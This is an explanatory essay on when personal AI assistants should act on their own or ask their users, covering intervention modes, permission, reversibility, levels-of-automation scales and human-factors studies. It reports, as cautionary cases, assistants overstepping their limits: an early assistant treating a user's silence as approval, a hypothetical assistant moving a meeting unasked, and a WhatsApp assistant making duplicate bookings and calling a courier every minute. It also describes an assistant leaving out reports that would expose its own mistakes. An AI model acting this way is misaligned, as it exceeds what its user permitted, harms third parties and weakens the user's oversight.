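# When a Personal AI Assistant Should Act on Its Own and When It Should Ask

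## What can a personal assistant do besides act or ask?

A personal AI assistant is software that does everyday tasks for one person, such as answering mail, arranging meetings, buying things and organizing files, through that person's own accounts. A single task can take many steps, and at each step the assistant has to decide how much to involve the person. It has more options than acting or asking, though people often describe the choice as between those two. An assistant that chooses badly can do damage or annoy the person.

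Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday," and two meetings that week fit the request. One is a regular catch-up on Tuesday with Sam Patel, a colleague. The other is on Wednesday with Sam Novak, a client at another company who is coming to go over a contract.

This problem predates the current products. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) discussed a program given the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The university might well have several Mitchells, and they pointed out that the request also leaves open which memos to send, how to send them, and what to do if the memos are confidential or Mitchell is out of town. The request about Sam similarly leaves out the hour on Thursday and who should tell Sam.

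### Seven ways to handle one request

An assistant's intervention mode is how it involves the user in a step. The table shows seven modes for a case where the assistant thinks "Sam" is more likely to mean Patel and has found a free slot on Thursday at ten.

| Intervention mode | What the assistant does | What happens if the user never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent action | Moves the meeting with Patel and sends no message | The meeting has moved |
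| Act and report | Moves the meeting with Patel, then tells the user | The meeting has moved |
| Delayed action | Announces that it will move the meeting with Patel in fifteen minutes unless the user objects | The meeting moves |
| Proposal | Prepares the new calendar entry and a note to Patel, for the user to adopt or ignore | Nothing changes |
| Clarifying question | Asks whether the user means Patel or Novak | The request waits |
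| Approval prompt | Asks for a yes or no to moving the meeting with Patel to Thursday at ten | Nothing changes |
| No action | Leaves the calendar alone and sends no message | Nothing changes, and the user may think it has |

The last column matters because a delayed action and an approval prompt can have almost the same wording. A user who reads either one straight away can stop a wrong move. If the user is on a plane, however, the delayed action goes ahead, while the approval prompt keeps waiting. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, an online guide that draws on conference talks and technical papers, describes a failure of delayed action in Electric Elves, an early research system of personal assistants. After five minutes without a reply, one assistant made decisions its user did not want. The guide's rule is that silence never counts as approval. If that is right, delayed action is acceptable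 only if the user has agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

The line between "silent action" and "act and report" is also less clear than the table suggests. Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, keeps an audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Users who have no reason to suspect a mistake probably won't check such a record, so an action that appears only there is silent for them.

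An assistant should also choose a mode for each step of a task, rather than one for the whole task. To move a meeting, it reads the calendar, looks for a free slot, changes the entry and informs the other person. Users don't want a message about the first two steps. Most of any useful assistant's work consists of harmless, silent steps like these, though silent action sounds sinister as a general policy. The hard choices concern the few steps that change something or involve contacting someone else.

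### Questions, approvals and notices

Product descriptions often say that a personal assistant "checks in", which can mean three things. The assistant may ask a clarifying question to get information it lacks, send an approval prompt to get consent for an action it has already chosen, or send a notice that needs no reply. According to the news site The Decoder, ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, asks for more details when it needs them to complete a goal and separately asks permission before any action with consequences.

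Suppose the assistant has settled on Patel and asks, "Move the meeting with Sam to Thursday at ten?" The user, who has been thinking about the contract all morning, says yes, and the assistant moves the wrong meeting with the user's consent. Including Patel's surname would let the user catch the mistake, but only if they read the prompt with some care. The question "Patel or Novak?" is harder to get wrong because the user can't answer it with a reflexive yes.

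An answer to a clarifying question has its own limits. The answer "Novak" identifies the meeting but does not tell the assistant whether it may move another appointment to make room for her. According to AI Engineer's guide, approval is also narrow. If a user approves sending a draft from a work account to a named colleague, that approval does not cover sending the same text to an outside mailing list, and any material change requires a new review. The guide also distinguishes approval of a single action from consent to an ongoing activity, such as monitoring a mailbox. A user who agrees to the monitoring has not approved any action the assistant might later take on the mail it finds.

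When an assistant tells the user what it has done, the user can learn of a mistake while there is still time to repair it, although the notice comes too late to prevent it.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an assistant can do, given its skill and the tools connected to it. Permission is what its user allows it to do. Autonomy is how much it may decide and do before the user must take part. The three can differ in a single case. Suppose the assistant can edit the calendar and write a good note to Novak. The user allows calendar changes but no outgoing mail, and wants to approve each calendar change first. This assistant has high capability, partial permission and little autonomy.

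It is easy to confuse what an assistant can do with what it is permitted to do, because connecting an account tends to grant both at once. The two can still be separated. Tom's Guide notes that giving Muse access to email does not necessarily mean allowing it to send messages. But account settings offer only coarse control. AI Engineer observes that logging in to an assistant or connecting a calendar to it does not specify every action the person intends. Knowledge about the user does not give an assistant permission either. An assistant that remembers its user likes afternoon meetings has no more right to send an invitation than it had before.

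Users don't always state exactly what they permit. "Move my meeting with Sam" surely permits the assistant to change the calendar entry, and probably permits the automatic update that goes out to Sam. Reasonable users would disagree about whether it also permits a personal apology to a client in the user's name, and the same user might allow it for one client but not another.

An assistant has even less permission when it starts a task itself, because it lacks the authority that even a vague request provides and has only whatever standing permission the user has given. If it notices that Wednesday's contract meeting clashes with a flight and moves the meeting unasked, it may be right about the clash and still have overstepped. In *Proactive Computing*, a survey of systems that act before anyone asks them to, Lee (2026) likewise distinguishes predicting a need from deciding whether to act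 on it. He argues that this decision is the central difficulty, and that more accurate prediction does not remove it.

OpenAI has built a version of this distinction into dots, the assistants it introduced in late September 2026. When a dot has no assigned task, it does background research through the user's connected apps, but in that mode it can only read. It cannot send messages, change content in apps or control the browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes a similar example. Without being asked, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves.

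### What an error costs

Whether a step needs the user depends a good deal on what happens if the assistant gets it wrong. Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo an action's effects, including its effects on other people. If the assistant moves Patel's catch-up by mistake, the user can drag it back in seconds, and Patel will hardly notice. If it moves Novak's meeting, she may book something else on Wednesday within the hour, and moving the entry back won't free her time again. AI Engineer calls a new action that makes up for a completed one "compensation", such as correcting a notice that has already gone out. It warns that compensation erases nothing, may need its own permission, and can fail.

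Some actions have no remedy. Etzioni and Weld gave the example of a program that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an earlier agent that used websites on a person's behalf, lists mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" as a risk and confirmation prompts before critical actions as a safeguard.

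Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If the assistant silently moves the wrong meeting, the user can easily undo the change on Monday, but by Wednesday afternoon, when Novak has failed to appear, it is too late. So how the assistant intervenes can change how reversible an action is in practice.

The consideration on the other side is interruption cost, the time, attention and annoyance that a question or notice causes the user. Etzioni and Weld made it a design principle that their program weigh the effort of finding information on its own against the nuisance of pestering a human. When a request gave only a surname, the program looked it up in the university's directory and asked the user only if it found several matches. Etzioni and Weld rejected the simpler policy of always asking, because the question is unnecessary for a surname like Satyanarayanan, which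 probably belongs to only one person. If the user left out the university, the search might cover the whole internet, so the program first estimated how much work it would take and, if the estimate was high, asked the user to narrow the description.

An assistant that must choose between two Sams can follow the same procedure. If Sam Novak wrote this morning to ask whether Thursday was possible, checking the mailbox shows which Sam the user means. Etzioni and Weld considered drawing inferences from recent mail but had not yet built this into their program. Current assistants can read the mailbox easily, but they may treat a merely suggestive clue as an answer.

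An assistant can act wrongly, or it can ask needlessly. With a fixed amount of information, a rule that makes one error rarer will generally make the other more common. For example, an assistant that always asks which Sam the user means will rarely move the wrong meeting, but it will tire a user who knows only one Sam. Gathering more information first can reduce both errors, though it takes time and means reading more of the user's mail.

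A clumsy assistant can be both wrong and annoying. In autumn 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint described a user in Bengaluru who asked Faff, an assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. He got bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund, and the courier begged him to stop the AI calls, which came every minute. The courier was not the assistant's user, and interruption cost as defined above does not include him, so his lost working time counts among the action's effects on other people.

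### From learning calendars to assistants with accounts

Researchers were building assistants for calendars and mail by the early 1990s, and one early design already had several intervention modes. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described software that watched how a person handled meeting invitations and email, stored each situation together with what the person did, and compared new situations with the stored ones. From the nearest matches it predicted an action and computed its confidence in that prediction:

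confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n/N)

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest past case in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases nearby. The terms d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases in which the user did something else. The agent consults N past cases, of which n are close enough to count. Suppose it consults five past invitations and all five are close enough. The user accepted four, the closest at a distance of 0.2, and refused one, at 0.4. The confidence that the user will accept is then (1 − (0.2 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 1)) × 5/5, or about 0.88.

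The agent compared this number with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it offered a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could call up at any time. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could demand more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. That option matters because the formula measures only how closely the present resembles the past, not how bad a mistake would be.

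If the past cases split evenly between two actions and are equally distant from the new case, the formula gives a confidence of zero and the agent offers nothing. The design had no step for asking the user which action was right. The agent did ask, after a wrong suggestion, whether its ratings of people and topics were to blame. The program that Etzioni and Weld described a year later could ask before making a suggestion.

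Calendar Apprentice, which AI Engineer dates to 1994, learned from users' corrections, such as cutting a proposed 60-minute meeting to 30 minutes. A correction alone doesn't show whether the user wants the change for all meetings or only for that one. LookOut, the scheduling system in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), worked out whether help was worth an interruption. *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (Myers, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that combined task and calendar management with "adjustable autonomy", meaning that the division of decisions between person and software could change.

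These systems worked in narrow domains that their builders had prepared for them. The mail agent of Maes and Kozierok represented each message only by hand-coded features, such as its sender and subject keywords. Language models removed much of the need for this preparation because they can read ordinary requests and operate ordinary websites. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a system with its own computer that could check a user's calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings, or plan a breakfast and buy the ingredients.

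The assistants on sale in late 2026 can do more. Tom's Guide reports that Muse can fill in forms, send email, book travel and make purchases, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Dots watch connected mail and calendars for problems the user has not mentioned, and OpenAI says they can log in to websites and complete purchases with the user's approval.

Meta and OpenAI both distinguish steps that need the user's approval from steps that don't. Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase but handles some "low-risk" tasks without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. OpenAI says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. Its announcement gives no figures for how often dots misjudge whether they already have permission or whether an action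 is important enough to check.

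## How are levels of automation defined, and what do the scales leave out?

Meta and OpenAI sort an assistant's steps into those that need the user's approval and those that don't. Engineers had a finer division almost fifty years ago. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They did not think anyone could yet build a vehicle to do this work entirely by itself, so they listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Researchers now call these the levels of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not.

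### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank's table ran to three pages, but most people know it from a summary with one line per level. The table below paraphrases the summary in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), and adds the nearest intervention mode for each.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest intervention mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | No action |
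| 2 | Lists all the options | Proposal with many options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Proposal with a few options |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Proposal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval prompt |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | Delayed action |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards | Act and report |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if the person asks | Silent action, with a record to consult |
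| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Silent action or act and report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Silent action |

Level 5 describes an approval prompt, and level 6 describes a delayed action. In the summary, the person at level 6 has a "restricted time" to object. In the original table, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which is a stricter requirement. Fifteen minutes is enough for a user at a desk but not for one on a plane. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original table had no function for stopping the computer, although level 6 seems to need one. An assistant that announces a delayed action should therefore include a way to stop it that works wherever the user reads the message.

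From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ in what the person learns afterwards. At level 7 the assistant has to tell the user that it moved Patel's meeting. At level 8 the user finds out only by asking, so a record like Muse's audit trail belongs at this level. At level 9 the assistant chooses what to report, which can spare the user a message about every file it renames. But an assistant that has confused Patel with Novak will treat the calendar change as routine, so it may well omit the report that would have exposed the mistake.

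The scale has no level for a clarifying question. Levels 2 and 3 come close when the user only has to pick from a list, such as the two meetings with a Sam. But an assistant may need to know something that isn't on any list, such as whether a colleague has to attend the contract meeting too. Johnson and colleagues point out that in the original table only the person can request options and only the computer can report. They infer that in that table the person always starts the activity and has a duty to monitor it. OpenAI's dots don't fit that arrangement because they look through a user's apps when they have no assigned task.

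Sheridan and Verplank limited their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step". Moving one calendar entry is such a step, but managing someone's calendar is not. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied the levels to whole activities and teams, and they quote Sheridan, who was surprised that people had taken the descriptions so seriously.

### Four functions in place of one number

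*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work involved in a single decision into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level. The model was meant to give them an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it.

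An email assistant might have the following profile.

| Function | What the assistant does | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads every incoming message | High |
| Analyzing it | Sorts the messages by urgency and summarizes them, though the user can open the originals | Fairly high |
| Choosing an action | Drafts one reply to each urgent message, for the user to edit or discard | Medium |
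| Acting | Sends a reply only after the user approves it | Fairly low |

Another assistant might read only the messages its user forwards to it, but answer each one immediately without showing anyone the reply first. Its level would be low for gathering information and high for acting. If someone averaged the four levels, this assistant and the one in the table could easily get the same number. A person choosing between them would want to know that the one in the table has access to all of the user's mail, and that the other can send a client something no human has read.

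Experiments also give some reason to treat the functions separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that the effects of automation depended on which function the computer took over.

But a low level for the last function doesn't guarantee the user much control. Suppose Novak writes to ask for a meeting on Thursday, and the email assistant files her message under newsletters. It drafts no reply, so the user has nothing to approve and no reason to suspect a problem. Johnson and colleagues ask whether finding the options is really a lower level of autonomy than selecting one. If the computer filters the options and the person can't see what it removed, the computer has a good deal of power over the decision. They also criticize the four-function model for ignoring how functions depend on each other. The misfiled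 message is an example of this dependence, since an error in analysis disabled the approval step.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on what the user still has to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. It describes five user roles, ordered from least to most agent autonomy.

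| User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and the results directly, and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, requests changes and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
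| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies missing information, and approves or rejects actions |
| Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The paper's running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is a consultant, the agent may ask a clarifying question about what they want from the report, but when the user is an approver, it chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks them to confirm.

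The roles overlap more than the table suggests. Agents at the lower levels also ask the user for passwords and for approval of consequential actions, as well as for other kinds of help. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at the collaborator level despite its confirmation prompts. At the top level, an observer can't give the agent any input, so an assistant that accepts the instruction "put that meeting back" is already below that level.

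Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so all five versions of their example use the same model, tools, computer and request. A capable agent can have little autonomy, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

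A developer can always make an agent stop and ask, but that doesn't make a lower level of autonomy easy to build. Feng and colleagues note that an agent has to identify what expertise and preferences its user can contribute, and when to ask for them. An assistant with low autonomy still serves its user badly if it asks about the wrong things.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the nonprofit METR, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could check the certificate when they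 assess risks or combine agents into a larger system.

A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Minor updates might get a faster review, but certification still suits personal assistants badly because users connect new accounts whenever they like. An outside body would have to test the assistant with every type of account in advance. A low autonomy level also doesn't guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money entirely by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a simple approval from its user to do so.

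They suggest measuring autonomy by running an agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as an observer-level agent. Otherwise the testers add approvals, then consultation and so on until it succeeds. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, so it doesn't quite match their own definition, which concerns how much user involvement the developer built in. An assistant that never asks anything and moves the wrong Sam's meeting a third of the time is highly autonomous by that definition, but it would probably fail the unaided round and end up at a lower level.

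### Should designers give up on levels?

Developers had been trying to turn the 1978 scale into a roadmap for autonomous vehicles, as if each level were harder to build than the one below. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board report to the US Secretary of Defense, called these attempts unproductive and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the debate over definitions of levels. The board argued that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that the work can be divided differently between person and computer in each one. Despite criticizing the levels, the board thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

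Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, agreed with the board and added objections of their own. They distinguished two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a failure would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers managed them closely. A machine can also have more freedom than its abilities justify. A single scale can't show whether an assistant's freedom matches its abilities, which people need to know when deciding how far to trust it.

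Johnson and colleagues had already applied this distinction to a version of level 6. A computer at that level is semi-autonomous going by the number. But it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task, and has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it works only under the person's direction. How autonomous a system is also depends on how one defines the task. A driverless car that can follow a road but can't handle traffic is fully autonomous if the task is only to follow an empty road. Similarly, an assistant may be fully autonomous at editing calendar entries but unable to agree on a new time with Novak.

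Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a consistent order. Delayed action (level 6) can leave the user with less control than acting and reporting (level 7), even though the scale ranks it as leaving more. If the user is on a plane when the assistant announces that it will move Patel's meeting in fifteen minutes, they will land to find an expired warning and have to work out whether the meeting was moved. At level 7, they would find a report of what the assistant had done and could start repairing any mistake at once.

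People working together also exchange messages that the task doesn't strictly require, such as "I'm running late". Johnson and colleagues argue that good teams depend on these messages and that levels of automation leave them out. For example, an assistant waiting for Novak's answer could usefully mention that she hasn't replied yet, which is neither a request for approval nor a report of a completed action.

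Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, suggest that researchers consider dropping levels altogether. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had hoped that designers could use a system's level to predict its effects on people's performance and workload. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that these predictions fail in complex workplaces. They found that only four of the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis had used participants other than students. They added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators, to those four. In routine operation, performance on the main task rose with the degree of automation in one of the five studies, fell in another and showed no relation in the other three.

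That is weak support for the predictions, but it doesn't refute them. The method ranked results as different only when the difference was statistically significant, so "no relation" may mean that a study was too small to detect one. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Their objection also applies less to personal assistants than to nuclear plants. They accept that levels may predict performance in simple work environments, and a person who has just installed an assistant is more like a student with a few hours' training than a reactor operator.

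Jamieson and Skraaning describe several airlines whose policies defined cockpit automation as a simple ladder of levels. After using these policies in training and operations, the airlines dropped them and let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order. An assistant's access to calendars, mail and payments is similar, because a user can grant any one without the others. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and no one said yes. That is weak evidence, though the speaker's group had reviewed the idea over five or six meetings.

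Jamieson and Skraaning respond to an article by the engineer David Kaber. By their account, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep levels because they were handy and because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. He cited the scale that car makers use for driving automation as evidence that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this scale excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the driving. They also argue that a critic can reject a theory that predicts badly without having a replacement ready.

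Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, again calls for descriptions of how people respond to different levels of automation, as a basis for more detailed frameworks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the four-function model he helped create and argues that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns. But Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if researchers use a separate scale for each function and adjust it to each situation, they may end up describing unique cases, which won't help the designer of the next system.

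### Describing an assistant that changes mode

Most of these objections concern levels as predictions or as milestones. Sheridan notes in his book that he and Verplank never intended the scale as guidance for design, but the scale can still describe a single step. Suppose the assistant reads the calendar without mentioning it (level 8) and asks which Sam the user means (no level). It then messages Sam Novak with the user's approval (level 5), and once she agrees to Thursday, it changes the calendar entry and tells the user (level 7). The average of these levels describes none of the steps. Using the highest level would rank an assistant that quietly reads a calendar above one that moves meetings and reports it.

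A single level is a poor label for a whole assistant. The mode for each kind of action is more useful to know. A user might let the assistant change her calendar and report the change, but require approval for outgoing mail. Maes and Kozierok let users set separate thresholds for different actions in 1993. But the settings multiply, and a user who faces dozens of them will probably leave most at their defaults. A broad role still helps, because a user who knows that she is the approver can expect the assistant to work alone until it gets stuck or something important comes up.

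Neither the role nor the 1978 scale defines what counts as important. If the assistant moves a meeting and then reports it, that is level 7 whether the meeting was Patel's catch-up or Novak's contract session, even though the user can easily undo only the change to Patel's. A designer therefore needs some other basis for choosing the level of each step. Feng and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open questions. They write that an agent instructed to seek approval before any consequential action may still have difficulty reliably determining which actions are consequential.

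## What happens to people when automation does more of the work?

An assistant that can't reliably recognize a consequential action will sometimes act when it should have asked, and its user then has to notice and repair the mistake. Long before AI assistants existed, human-factors researchers were studying how well people do this, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students at simulators. Unlike the people in those studies, an assistant's user often isn't sitting in front of the machine.

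### The work left for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who consider human operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer handles normal running, while an operator watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that automation deprives operators of the practice and knowledge they need for both jobs.

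Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. A person usually takes over when something is already wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

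Knowledge of how a plant works fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge thought they develop this knowledge only by acting on a process and seeing the results. She mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what is happening right now. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive fifteen minutes to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions more than a list of readings. An operator called in by an alarm has none of this preparation and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

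People are bad at watching an automatic system. According to vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Plants often made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

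Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. If engineers installed it because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only check whether the results look acceptable. And if the engineers automated the task because they considered human judgment inadequate for it, it is unclear why they would rely on that judgment to catch the computer's errors.

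Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping the plant is cheap and simple. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can contain it.

She did not consider closer checking an easy answer. She cited a study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A user who rereads every message the assistant has sorted is in the same position. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get less practice on the job than operators who deal with alarms all day.

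*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are. Later researchers tried to measure them.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on in the system they are responsible for, what it means and what will probably happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make decisions. They had different amounts of control over the decisions, and at some point the expert system failed.

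After the system failed, people who had been relying on it made decisions more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they follow decisions than when they make them.

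Two details of the experiment support that explanation. The participants had no second task, so competing work can't have drawn their attention away. They also didn't report a lighter workload when the system did more, so they seem to have lost awareness without getting an easier job.

The same thing can easily happen with an assistant. A user who compares three flights before choosing one will probably remember that the connection in Frankfurt is tight. If the assistant picks the flight and the user accepts it, the user may not remember that there is a connection at all, and will be slower to react when the first leg is late.

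### Eighteen experiments

The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning later criticized covered 18 experiments, each comparing two or more degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes over more of one function, or when it moves on to a later one, such as from analyzing information to choosing an action. The researchers expected more automation to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

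Some of the same researchers defended the idea in a 2020 article, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. The more the system does, the faster and more accurate the surgeon should be. But if it makes an error, performance should suffer most for the surgeon who was getting the most help.

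For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average tau | Results of individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Better in twelve, worse in one, no relation in three |
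| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in five, no decline in four |
| Workload as people perceive it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in six, higher in two, no relation in four |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in five, higher in two, no relation in four |

The benefit in the first row is much better established than the harms. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Even so, the result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two-sided tests would have doubled the probabilities for the other two rows, and both results would also have missed the threshold. Endsley and Kaber ran both of the experiments in which awareness rose with automation, and Endsley was one of the people who first documented the loss of awareness.

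The meta-analysis also found that the harm seemed to grow sharply when automation helped to choose the action, rather than only gathering or analyzing information. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau for routine performance rose to 0.68, and for performance after a breakdown it fell to −0.90. The researchers' explanation, similar to that of Endsley and Kiris, was that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better, so they cope better when the machine stops. They therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a person might have to take over. They also doubted the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, since they found no degree below which more automation was free of risk.

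The striking −0.90 has a narrow basis. Judging by the results for individual studies, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The idea that harm grows at this point is plausible and fits the rest of the evidence, but it needs more support.

If it is right, an assistant can be on the riskier side of the line even when the user approves every action. An assistant that drafts a single reply and asks for a yes has already chosen the action for the user. Summarizing Novak's message and asking what the user wants to tell her would put the assistant on the other side, but this is much less convenient, and many users would rather have the draft.

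### Trained crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning had already complained that most of the pooled experiments used students. They then looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they describe an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the equipment that relieves excess pressure, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized system.

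Situation awareness rose as the help increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload didn't change measurably, and neither did the crews' performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't really tested the effect, because the automation didn't fail. In the simulation, a valve failed to close but the computerized procedures kept working, so more help from them might well have improved the crews' performance. For a personal assistant, this is equivalent to handling a cancelled flight correctly, whereas the effect concerns an assistant that books the wrong flight. The objection seems right, and it greatly limits what the experiment can show about failures of automation.

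They also disputed the measure of awareness. For that measure, operators judged how important various plant readings were at a given moment, but they weren't asked what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had defended the measure in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation that appears to cover the same experiment, arguing that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another study. That suggests the measure detects something real, but doesn't establish that it detects knowledge of the plant's current state.

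Crews reported more of the expected "out-of-the-loop" performance problems as automation increased. The presentation reports a statistically reliable effect on these ratings and lists it as support for the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because measured performance hadn't changed. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight because the questions addressed the issue more directly than the rest of the study. People are often poor judges of their own performance, so this result does little to settle the disagreement.

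Wickens and colleagues added that each counterbalanced condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a real difference. They also noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in a failure. A year earlier, however, Jamieson and Skraaning had classified what seems to be the same result as routine performance in their response to Kaber. The label doesn't change the finding of no effect. But if the researchers could classify the task both ways, realistic work may not divide neatly into routine operation and failure.

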